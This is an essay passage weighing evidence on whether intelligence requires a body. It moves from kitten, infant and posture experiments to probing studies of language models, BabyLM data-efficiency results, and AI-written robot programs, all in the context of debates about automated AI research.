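Experiments on young animals and children give better evidence than test scores do about whether reasoning grows out of sensing and moving, because researchers can change what a learner experiences and see what it then fails to learn.

The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser draw on research of this kind to advise people who build machines. Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, state the embodiment hypothesis as the idea that intelligence emerges when an agent interacts with an environment by sensing and moving. They take six lessons from babies, and argue that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is "crucial" to the flexible and inventive intelligence of human beings. That could mean any of three things:

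1. Intelligence cannot arise without a body.
2. Some concepts are out of reach without a body.
3. A body is one efficient teacher among others.

If intelligence cannot arise without a body, a software system will never have it. If only some concepts need a body, the system will lack those concepts, which may or may not matter for AI research. If a body only makes learning more efficient, the system can learn the same things in another way, though perhaps more slowly.

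### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around freely, and its movements pulled the other along. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass-topped table with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the shallow side from the apparent drop, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop visual skills.

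Hein and colleagues later tested whether the passengers had simply become too timid or sluggish to respond. Each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was a passenger. On the cliff, the same kitten succeeded with the first eye and failed with the second, which general timidity cannot explain.

But other researchers found the carousel result hard to repeat. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues asked whether the passengers had failed because they had nothing interesting to look at. Some kittens watched toy cars race round a track, and others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell the two sides of the cliff apart without walking, while kittens that had similar light but less reason to pay attention did not. Walking may matter mainly because it gives an animal a reason to look where it is going. The kittens could still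 move their heads, so the experiment does not show that an animal can learn to see without moving at all.

This learning can also be quick. According to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, kittens kept in the dark for their first 27 days initially showed no preference for the shallow side, but caught up with other kittens after about a week of light.

Held found a similar pattern in adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they controlled it themselves. The later evidence is mixed here too. Several teams found that people adapted just as well when someone else moved them, and a few found that people adapted without moving.

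### Babies who drive before they can crawl

Human babies begin to avoid drops soon after they begin to crawl. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, review the evidence that crawling causes the change. Mothers report that new crawlers will plunge off a bed, but that within two to four weeks they stop at the edge. Falls do not seem to teach them this, since babies who have fallen more are little or no more cautious. Babies can also see depth before they crawl. When researchers lower six-month-olds who can't yet crawl towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, the babies put out their arms to meet it. Over the deep side, they keep their arms in and land happily on their bellies.

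Crawling and caution might both result from a maturing brain. To test whether moving around itself makes babies cautious, Audun Dahl and colleagues took babies who could not crawl and randomly chose some of them to drive a small powered cart, which moved forward when they pulled a joystick. They then lowered all the babies onto the deep and shallow sides of the cliff and measured their heart rates. Heart rates differed more between the two sides for the babies who had driven than for the others, which suggests that driving had made them wary of the drop.

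The researchers also put the babies in a "moving room", where the side walls slide while the baby sits still. This creates a false sense of movement, like the one adults get when the train next to theirs pulls out. The drivers swayed more with the walls than the other babies did, and only the drivers who swayed more showed the extra wariness. Anderson and colleagues explain that a baby who controls its own movement learns to keep its balance by using the scenery flowing past on either side. At the edge of a drop, most of that flow disappears and the baby feels unsteady.

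This is better evidence than the carousel experiment because the babies were randomly assigned and the study identifies a likely mechanism. But the babies drove with a joystick, so they needed to control their movement, though not to produce it with their own limbs. Some babies who had never driven or crawled also reacted to the moving walls, and they tended to be warier than the others. Anderson and colleagues accept that moving around independently may not be necessary for such changes, but they consider it important because it virtually guarantees the experiences that cause them.

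Moving about also seems to help babies with a more abstract skill, finding hidden objects. Babies of eight or nine months will often search for a toy in its first hiding place even after watching someone move it to a second. In a study of babies aged eight and a half months, 76 per cent of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker searched in the right place after a three-second delay, compared with 13 per cent of those who could not yet move about. Babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who could not move about, perhaps because the effort left them little attention for anything else.

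Seven babies with spina bifida, a condition that often delays crawling, showed the same pattern. They found a hidden toy on 14 per cent of trials before they could crawl and 64 per cent afterwards. They began to crawl at between eight and a half and thirteen and a half months, so age alone is less likely to explain the improvement. But Anderson and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that crawling causes babies to search better. Some change in the brain could still cause both the crawling and the better searching.

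An experiment with children aged four to six separated the effect of walking from the effect of choosing the route. The children had to learn where objects were in a large room. Some walked alone, some walked with an adult leading them, some sat in a wheelchair while an adult chose the route and pushed them, and some sat in the wheelchair and told the adult where to go. The children who walked alone and those who directed the wheelchair remembered the locations best. Choosing the route helped them remember, and walking made little difference.

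This seems to conflict with Held's finding about people in wheelchairs, but the tasks differed. Held's subjects had to correct the direction in which they walked, which they could obviously practice by walking, while the children had to remember a layout. An agent in a purely digital environment might get the same benefit, at least for layouts, since it too can choose where to go and find out what is there.

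### Learning again in each new posture

Karen Adolph's experiments with babies support the embodied view more strongly. In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph (2000) tested nineteen nine-month-olds who had, on average, 104 days' experience of sitting but only 45 of crawling. She placed each baby at the edge of a real gap, 76 centimetres deep, with a toy on the far side and an adult ready to catch the baby. She varied the gap's width to find the widest one each baby could safely reach across, which averaged about 27 centimetres when sitting and 10 when crawling.

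Adolph then offered the babies gaps that were too wide for them. They judged the risk well when sitting and fell on only 19 per cent of these trials, but the same babies fell on 61 per cent when crawling in the same session. Six of them tried every gap as crawlers, including one 90 centimetres wide, which Adolph likens to "crawling into thin air". They also learned little from falling. When she repeated a gap straight after a fall, the babies tried it again 88 per cent of the time. A second experiment, with seventeen babies, gave the same results.

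Adolph concludes that the babies had learned how far they could lean without toppling over. If they had learned that drops are dangerous, they should have been careful in both postures. A sitting baby sways around the hips, a crawling baby around the wrists and a walking baby around the ankles. Each posture also uses different muscles and gives a different view of the ground, so the baby has to relearn its limits in each one.

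Adolph had seen the same thing in a longer study that followed babies from crawling to walking. New crawlers plunged headfirst down steep slopes, and over several weeks they learned to refuse them or slide down. When they began to walk, they tried to walk down the slopes they had recently refused, and they took just as long to learn the second time. Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, ruled out age as the reason by comparing twelve-month-olds at an adjustable drop. Experienced crawlers refused to go over, while new walkers repeatedly stepped off the edge.

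The babies Adolph studied kept the same brain and body, but when they began using that body in a new way, weeks of learning became useless for the task and they had to repeat part of their upbringing. The sceptic's argument depends on each new generation of machines having to do the same. The change the babies went through was also much smaller than the one in Chollet's thought experiment, which puts a human brain in an octopus's body.

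But the skill the babies had to relearn was balance. A robot with a redesigned leg would probably need similar practice, but a language model with a better training method would not, because it has no body to balance. The babies' learning was also flexible within each posture. They kept improving even as their bodies and abilities changed from week to week. Babies who had not practised on Adolph's slopes judged them about as well as those who had, so everyday experience on flat floors had taught them enough to handle an unfamiliar danger.

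### Knowledge that comes before experience

Adolph notes that chicks and goats avoid a large drop without any experience of one. When Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested chicks, lambs and young goats on the visual cliff in 1960, none crossed to the deep side. Animals that the researchers placed there froze, as Simply Psychology recounts.

Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke think that human babies also begin with a good deal of knowledge. Theories of "core knowledge" hold that a baby starts with well-developed abilities in a few areas that matter for survival, and that broader learning adjusts them later. This view fits the finding that babies can see depth months before they crawl. It also fits a report by Anderson and colleagues that nerve cells in the eye fire spontaneously before there is anything to see, and that this activity helps organise the part of the brain that handles vision.

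However, even a baby who cannot crawl has spent months looking, reaching and being carried. An ability that appears early may therefore still depend on experience. Anderson and colleagues complain that researchers looking for the origins of an ability tend to mistake its first signs for the mature skill. For example, the babies who kept their arms in over the deep side of the cliff could see that the surface was far away but did not yet treat the drop as dangerous.

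The chicks show more clearly that an individual can have useful knowledge of the physical world without first learning it through its own body. Their ancestors all had bodies, though, and evolution favoured those that stayed away from edges. A sceptic could therefore say that a body is necessary somewhere in a learner's history, even if the learner itself doesn't need one. This weaker claim is harder to test, and it does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. A language model learns from text written by people with bodies, which may be enough to meet the requirement.

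### Childhood as a time to explore

Even if a machine needs no body, it might still need something like a childhood. Human childhood is unusually long and takes a lot of energy. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, points out that chimpanzees can feed themselves by about the age of seven, while human children cannot until at least fifteen, even in foraging societies. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20 per cent in an adult.

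Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, thinks these resources let children explore. Every learner has to choose between using what it already knows and trying something that may turn out worse but will teach it more. Children can take that risk because adults feed and protect them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview recorded in October 2025, she describes her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado and turns it over, but eats hardly any of it.

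Gopnik compares development to a computing method called simulated annealing. A program that makes only small improvements to its current answer can get stuck on one that is better than similar answers but much worse than a very different one. In simulated annealing, the program starts with large random jumps between answers and gradually makes smaller ones. In Gopnik's view, childhood is the period of large jumps, and adulthood is when people refine what they found.

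Gopnik and her colleagues tested children and adults with a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right blocks on it. At first, both groups thought the box was more likely to respond to single blocks than to need a combination. The researchers then showed them evidence that it needed a combination and gave them new blocks to try. The children tended to put the right combinations on the box, but the adults did not.

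In another experiment, some blocks earned a reward and others brought a penalty, depending on the combination of two features. For example, black striped blocks might bring a penalty, while black spotted ones earned a reward. After one penalty, adults decided to avoid everything black, so they never discovered their mistake. Preschool children kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

Gopnik acknowledges that these results are exceptions. Adults almost always do better than children in laboratory tasks, and children are worse at making useful new tools. The children may have done better here because they had fewer expectations to overcome, not because a child's mind searches differently. Gopnik says in the interview that a learner with a lot of experience is right to demand more evidence before giving up a belief. Testing adults with no experience of machines would help distinguish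 these explanations, but such adults are hard to find.

Gopnik, in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, suggests that this exploratory period may be the key to human creativity. Even if she is right, a machine may not need fifteen years of it. Computers already run simulated annealing, and they can do it quickly when a computer can also check the results. Childhood is long partly because a body has to grow and partly because each experiment takes time to produce a result. Exploration also doesn't have to come first. Gopnik mentions that honeybees divide the work, with scouts exploring while other bees exploit what is already known. An AI company could do the same with copies of a model, though it would have to pay for many trials that led nowhere.

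Gopnik also says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Her reason, according to *Transmission versus truth*, the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of one of her talks, is that different abilities get in the way of one another. Children are good at exploring, adults at gathering resources, and older people at caring for others and passing on what they know, but no one can have all of these abilities to the full at once.

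This is a problem for Good, whose ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. It is also a problem for the sceptic who says that general intelligence requires a body. If there is no general intelligence, the sceptic would have to show separately that each ability needed for AI research requires a body. And a conflict between abilities within one brain need not limit a group of machines, because some could explore while others plan.

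### How far the results reach

The experiments fit best with the view that a body is one efficient means of learning among others. Toy cars, a joystick and a wheelchair with a cooperative adult each provided some of the learning that normally comes from walking.

The evidence that some concepts require a body is weaker. The babies in Adolph's research apparently needed practice in each posture to judge their balance, which isn't surprising because balance is a fact about a particular body. Knowledge of places is a better test. In one study, nine young adults with spina bifida and nine without it learned routes while someone drove them around. Those with spina bifida took longer, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. Among them, those who could walk did better than those who used wheelchairs. Limited movement may therefore make it harder to learn about places, but it didn't prevent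 participants from doing so. Spina bifida can also affect the brain directly, which might explain some of the difference.

None of the experiments tests whether intelligence can arise without a body, because every kitten and child had one. Even the kittens carried on the carousel could feel, hear and turn their heads. Researchers can prevent or delay certain movements, but they cannot raise an animal without a body.

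The experiments are also weak evidence on whether a machine could learn by another route. The brains of kittens and babies evolved in moving bodies and may depend on movement only because it was always available. Yudkowsky made the same point about feral children. The carousel deprived a kitten of control over its movement without offering the missing information in another form. Passive kittens did learn when Walk gave them something else to hold their attention.

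The researchers also measured abilities very different from those that AI research requires. They recorded whether an animal avoided a drop or a child found a toy, and nobody followed the passenger kittens or late crawlers to see how the experience affected abstract reasoning years later. The researchers also couldn't speed up the babies' experience to find out how much of the time was necessary.

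A direct test would give a child's experience to a learner without an evolved brain. Gopnik mentions that Mike Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, is putting small cameras on babies to record what they see. A model trained on such recordings gets part of a child's experience, but it cannot choose where to look.

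## What machines learn with and without bodies

Language models learn without a body, so studying them comes close to an experiment that nobody can run on kittens or babies. Because people with bodies wrote the training text, though, the results can show only how much a learner can pick up about the physical world from other people's words.

### Reading a board out of a network

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Some suspect that it stores only facts about which words tend to follow which, and that nothing inside it corresponds to the things the words describe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language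 model, Othello-GPT, on the transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. Each transcript listed the squares played, like a sentence of up to 60 words. The transcripts did not state the rules, or even that the squares form a grid.

After training, the model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that excluded one of these openings. It still made almost no illegal moves in games that began that way, so it can't have been repeating games it had memorised.

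To find out how the model managed this, the researchers used a probe, a second, much smaller program that predicts the state of the board from the model's internal numbers. As Othello-GPT reads a transcript, it turns each move into a list of 512 numbers and recalculates the list in each of its eight layers. The researchers trained the probe on the numbers for many positions, along with the true contents of every square, and then tested it on new positions. If a probe gets new positions right, the numbers must contain information about the board. The best probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26 per cent when it used numbers from an untrained network.

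A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that a single disc had changed colour. They then let the calculation continue, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a simpler probe works if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

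Part of a probe's score can come from easy clues, though. Someone who recorded where each player placed discs, but never turned any over, would still get roughly 80 per cent of the squares right. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measures how far a probe gets from that baseline towards a perfect score. A simple probe that looks for black and white gets about 74 per cent of the squares right, which is below the baseline and so proves nothing. The Othello result holds up well when the probe looks for "mine" and "yours" instead, as it then gets about 99 per cent right, covering 92 per cent of the distance.

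### A map made of words

Othello-GPT was trained only on moves, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried the same probing method on Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places and trained probes to turn the resulting numbers into latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the places' locations, but only 36 per cent for places within New York City, such as schools and bridges.

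Some of the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model stored only the country each place belongs to, a probe trained on real coordinates could learn where the countries are and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training, then testing the probe on that country. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 0, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, which seems fair.

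Place names also contain many clues to location, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does. Garg finds that spelling alone accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in location for places around the world. The probe accounts for about three-quarters of the rest, so the model has learned much that is not in the names. In New York City, spelling alone accounts for 33 per cent, so the probe's 36 per cent is no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

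A model can learn a rough map of the world from text alone. But people have written a great deal about where cities are, and a position on a map or a game board is easy to state exactly, whereas hardly anyone writes down how firmly they grip an egg.

### Concepts of things that people see and touch

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales cover general qualities, such as how pleasant or how large a thing is. The others measure how much people experience it through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands, legs and torso. For "flower", a rater would judge how exciting a flower is and how much people experience it by smelling it.

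People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues tested whether four models from OpenAI and Google differed from people more than people differed from one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no sign that the model differed more. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

This is roughly what we would expect if words carry some parts of a concept better than others. The missing parts may not have to come from the corresponding sense, however. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with very limited sight have ideas about colour similar to sighted people's. But those people could still touch things and move about, so language was making up for only one missing sense.

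Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had learned from pictures as well as text. They came closer to people than their text-only predecessors did, especially on the scales most closely related to sight, such as how easily a word calls up an image. How closely a scale related to sight explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's. GPT-4 also differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pictures. GPT-4 had all six of the successes on the senses and movement, and Gemini had none, although it had learned from pictures too.

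Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, made a cleaner comparison using three pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a text-only model and a version of it trained further on pictures, and both were given only text. The researchers used the models' internal numbers to predict the brain activity and eye movements of 52 people who had read the same 148 sentences in a scanner. Training on pictures made no real difference to how well a model predicted brain activity overall. In two of the three pairs, it improved predictions of when readers looked back at earlier words, and it gave a larger advantage in predicting brain activity for more visual sentences. That last effect explained less than 3 per cent of the variation between sentences. Training on pictures seems to improve a model's handling of visible things slightly and to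 change the rest of its language very little.

More capable models still differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list their associations with words such as "justice". The models gave more related words and fewer feelings than people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the mix of associations for each word with people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Larger models did no better than small ones.

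When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models directly how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion or movement, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better on these questions. So the models had learned much of what people associate with these words, but made little use of it unless asked. A model could also score well on direct questions without anything like bodily experience. Researchers have published ratings for tens of thousands of words, and *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes training models on them.

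All of these studies measure how closely a model resembles people, which is a reasonable way to test the claim that human concepts depend on human bodies. Resemblance is weaker evidence of ability, because a system can be unlike people and still be good at a job. For example, a model whose concept of a torso differs from a person's might still be able to find the fault in a training program.

### A child's share of the data

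Language models learn from far more words than any child hears. Xu and colleagues estimate that a person would need about 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. In two lines of research, scientists study what a machine can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child hears.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contained 61 hours of video and 37,500 transcribed utterances, from about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. The network learned by association. It adjusted its internal numbers so that it represented a video frame and an utterance from the same moment more similarly, and frames and utterances that did not belong together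 less similarly. Nothing in it was specific to language, and nobody labelled the objects for it.

Vong and colleagues then tested the network much as psychologists test toddlers, by having it pick which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". On scenes from the child's own surroundings, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a similar network that had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the video, the score fell almost to chance, which confirms that the network was learning from the pairing of words and sights.

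The network did much worse with new pictures of single objects on a white background, getting 34.7 per cent right while CLIP got 99.4. It had connected many words with the child's own things, such as a ball or crib, but recognised other examples of them poorly. Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting". The second test supports him less than the first, but the network had only a hundredth of the child's experience to learn from.

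The experience was also untidy, because people talk to babies about things that are out of sight or that the baby isn't looking at. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports that what infants see and hear match less well than the pictures and captions in machine-training datasets. Vong and colleagues estimate that one clearly labelled picture is worth at least seven ordinary utterances. Children learn well from this poorer material, so comparing only the number of examples understates the gap between them and machines.

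The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, sets a similar problem with text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits entrants in the two main tracks to 10 million or 100 million words.

| Learner | Training material |
|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues' network | 37,500 utterances and 61 hours of video |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned pictures |
| BabyLM, smaller track | Up to 10 million words |
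| BabyLM, larger track | Up to 100 million words |
| Llama 2 | About 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) |

Llama 2 therefore had roughly 20,000 times as much text as the larger BabyLM track allows. The best system in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), trained on 100 million words, scored 78 per cent on a test of grammar but only 55 per cent on a test of basic knowledge about the world. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either. A modest amount of text seems to teach a machine grammar well before it teaches it much about the world. A toddler is more likely to be ahead on knowledge of the world, having spent its time with the things that sentences describe.

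Even the grammar scores overstate how well models learn compared with children. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, find that models trained on childlike amounts of text generally remain below the human level on grammar tests. They also point out that a model may go through its text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. An entrant with 100 million words of text can therefore train on a billion words, counting repeats. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules also put no limit on computing power.

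### What the gap implies about development

A child has an evolved brain, a body, adults who point at things and some control over what happens next. The gap in data efficiency between children and machines shows that at least one of these helps learning a great deal, or that people have a better way of learning, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

BabyLM tests two simple versions of the developmental idea. The first is that machines learn badly because their material is unlike a child's, in which case conversations with children should help them more than encyclopaedia articles do. Bazin and colleagues find a mixed effect, and the winner of the smaller track in 2025 used no speech addressed to children. The second is that machines need to start with easy material, as children do, in which case sorting the text from simple to complex should help. Entrants have sorted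 it by sentence length, variety of words and complexity of grammar, but none of these has brought consistent gains.

This counts against the idea that what models lack is a childlike syllabus, at least for text and current kinds of model. It leaves open whether a learner has to act. Bazin and colleagues also report that the order of material makes a substantial difference when it is based on the model's own progress, which is closer to how a child chooses what to play with.

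For an intelligence explosion, the size of the gap matters less than whether it occurs in learning from text or in physical learning. A company with a vast store of text can make up for inefficient learning with computing power and get through 20,000 years of reading in months. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues that language models' lack of a body is partly a strength, because training on large datasets is much quicker than learning from action. Inefficiency causes delay mainly in physical learning, as with the robot that had to fall over 10,000 times.

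A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. Tom Davidson takes such comparisons as proof that far more efficient learning is possible, and expects automated researchers to discover it quickly. But a sixteen-year-old has already been awake for some 90,000 hours, and has spent them learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Because the 20 hours come at the end of this long development, the example supports the sceptic's case as much as Davidson's. It can't show, however, that every new machine would have to go through those 90,000 hours again.

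### Robots that practise

Developmental robotics, in which engineers let robots build up skills in stages, tries to restore the choice that a head camera leaves out. One method gives the robot a form of curiosity:

1. Before each action, the robot predicts what its sensors will register afterwards.
2. It acts, and records how wrong the prediction was.
3. It sorts its actions into groups, such as pushing a ball or waving an arm, and tracks whether its errors in each group are shrinking.
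4. It usually takes its next action from the group where errors are shrinking fastest, and now and then tries something else at random.

The third step matters most, because a robot that only sought out surprises would sit forever in front of a television showing static, which never becomes predictable. A robot that follows its own progress in learning soon leaves the static alone. Once it can predict what the ball will do, it moves on to something slightly harder. Its progress determines the order of its lessons, without a teacher. Such a robot wastes fewer attempts, but each attempt still takes as long as before.

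Robots lack practice. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), who work for three Chinese technology companies, point out in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* that robots have nothing like the store of text that made language models possible. Most methods of teaching a robot a new task require new demonstrations or further training. Text also contains almost no figures about touch, such as how hard to squeeze a particular object.

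A general AI model could control the robot to get around the shortage. Bai and colleagues report an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used camera images to choose where a robot's hand should go at each step. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials across 42 tasks, far ahead of two other language models. That is impressive for a system that was not built for robots, but it is much too unreliable for home use.

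Experience helps, though how much depends on the setting. In a system called EmbodiedEvo, an AI model practised each task in one scene and wrote down what it had learned. In new scenes, these notes raised its success rate from 8.5 to 30.2 per cent. Another system, EmbodiedRSI, revises its own programs and chooses physical experiments to decide between competing explanations of a failure. It reportedly succeeds in 77 and 87 per cent of trials on two standard sets of tasks, and in 71 per cent on a real robot. The tasks differ, so these percentages can't be compared directly.

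Bai and colleagues use the general model only to develop a program for each task. The model writes the program, runs it on a simulated two-armed robot at a cluttered table, reads the record of what went wrong, and revises the program. When the program is good enough, they freeze it and test it on 100 new arrangements of the objects. It must succeed in at least 95 of them without a single unsafe movement. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming system, produced frozen programs for four of the seven tasks. Most came from a first draft that already met the targets.

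All 18 attempts at the other three tasks failed, including five that used GPT-6. On the hardest task, programs succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 trials but had to stop for safety reasons in 3 to 16. They could do the job most of the time, but they could not reliably avoid doing something dangerous. All the testing took place in simulation, with objects rearranged on the table but no new kinds of room.

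The successful programs and EmbodiedEvo's notes passed one machine's physical experience to another as a file, whereas the sceptic's argument requires every generation of machines to repeat a slow upbringing. Bai and colleagues ran three of the programs on new arrangements without an AI model, and the programs succeeded in 148 of 150 trials. They succeeded in 147 when run by a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had read only a short description of each program. EmbodiedEvo's notes also helped two other models, by about 9 and 6 percentage points.

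In all eight controlled comparisons, an author that revised the previous version of a program, with the record of its trials, produced a better program than one that started from nothing. Most of the advantage seems to have come from having the earlier program, and only a little from the record.

A new AI model can easily use the saved programs without repeating the learning that produced them, because the robot stays the same. But the programs call on a fixed set of commands, such as moving the hand to a given position, and a robot with different arms might make them useless, so the learning might have to be repeated. Adolph's babies similarly had to relearn their limits when they changed posture.

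### LeCun's objection, and what video and simulation can replace

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that people are specialists and that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. In his view, text contains only a small part of what a child learns by watching and acting. Someone who reaches for a full glass can foresee that it may tip over and plan the movement accordingly, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text. LeCun would rather build world models, which predict how a situation will change, particularly in response to an action, and have them learn largely from video. They should predict that the glass will fall and spill, but ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the shape of the splash.

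Othello-GPT is evidence against the strongest form of this objection. It learned only to predict the next move in a game transcript, and it developed an internal representation of the board that it used to choose moves. But it had 20 million games with fixed rules, and each transcript fully specified the state of play, whereas a description of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything about the kitchen.

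LeCun's argument is also about one method of building AI, and it supports embodiment less than it may appear to. A system that learns from video needs something like eyes, but it doesn't need hands or a childhood. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would first require a better design. Automated researchers might be slow to find one. Reed told Transformer that they would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms. But that would be a limit on their research ability, which a body wouldn't obviously remove.

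A model that learns only from video has no control over what it sees, and neither did the passenger kittens on the carousel. A recording of someone opening a jar shows the turn of the wrist but not the force. Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, therefore look to models that connect their words with things by acting through robots.

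In a simulation, the machine regains control because it can act and see what follows. According to Transformer, Davidson argues that practice in enough digital environments would produce a good general method of learning, even though the specific skills would not carry over. A doctor who retrains as a lawyer has to learn the law but doesn't have to learn to read again. If the method worked across many digital tasks, a small amount of real experience might be enough to extend it to the physical world.

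Transformer also gives the sceptics' reply that an AI must already understand messy reality before it can build a realistic practice world in which to learn about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. The circularity objection is strongest for cloth, liquids and people, which are hard to simulate. It is weaker for a rigid box on a table, because engineers have long known the physics of rigid boxes and can write it down themselves.

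The robot results suggest an answer between the two. GPT-6 Astra's 22.5 per cent shows that some ability carries over from text and pictures to a mechanical arm, but that a great deal doesn't. Bai and colleagues point out that a clever program can sometimes avoid needing the missing knowledge. For example, a robot that supports a fragile object from below doesn't need to know how hard it can squeeze.

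### What physical learning costs in time

In the safety test in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai and colleagues calculate that a program that completes 100 trials without an unsafe movement could still have a true rate of unsafe movements as high as 3.6 per cent. By the same method, showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,700 faultless trials. If each trial on a real robot lasts two minutes, one robot would have to work continuously for about five days, and a hundred robots for about an hour and a quarter. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the hundred robots would need about five days.

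This covers checking one finished skill. Learning the skill takes further trials, and every serious change to the program would require another check. If a company has enough robots, all of this still takes only days or weeks for a single skill, far less time than a childhood. Buying and maintaining the robots may be a greater obstacle than the time the trials take, except in slow tests such as those for wear.

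Industrial knowledge can also be slow to collect because it exists only in the habits of the people who do the work. Reed imagines that every employee of the chip maker TSMC wears a camera and explains each step aloud. He suspects that an AI company would need months of these recordings before it could begin, that its first attempt to use them would fail, and that such problems would add several years to the process. His estimate is a guess, but chip-making is the right place to look for this delay, because both loops that involve chips depend on factories.

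A similar delay is harder to find in the software loop, where comparing two training methods takes only computers. The weaknesses that Xu and colleagues found, in the smell of flowers and the use of the torso, have no obvious bearing on that work. Reed objects that AI research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, which people acquire over years of practice. That may well be true, but the practice they need is in doing research, and if the experiments run on computers, a machine can get that practice there too, as fast as the experiments allow.

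AI research needs physical computers, and Reed includes running them among the skills it requires. The largest clusters use as much power as a small city, and somebody has to replace failed parts. People already do this work and can continue while machines write the software, so an AI system without hands can rely on them for as long as they are willing to help.

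## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Several groups have given AI systems research problems that require only a computer. Whether such an experiment makes an intelligence explosion more or less plausible depends on what the system improved, who judged the result, whether each gain helped produce the next, and where the gains stopped.

### Self-play in games

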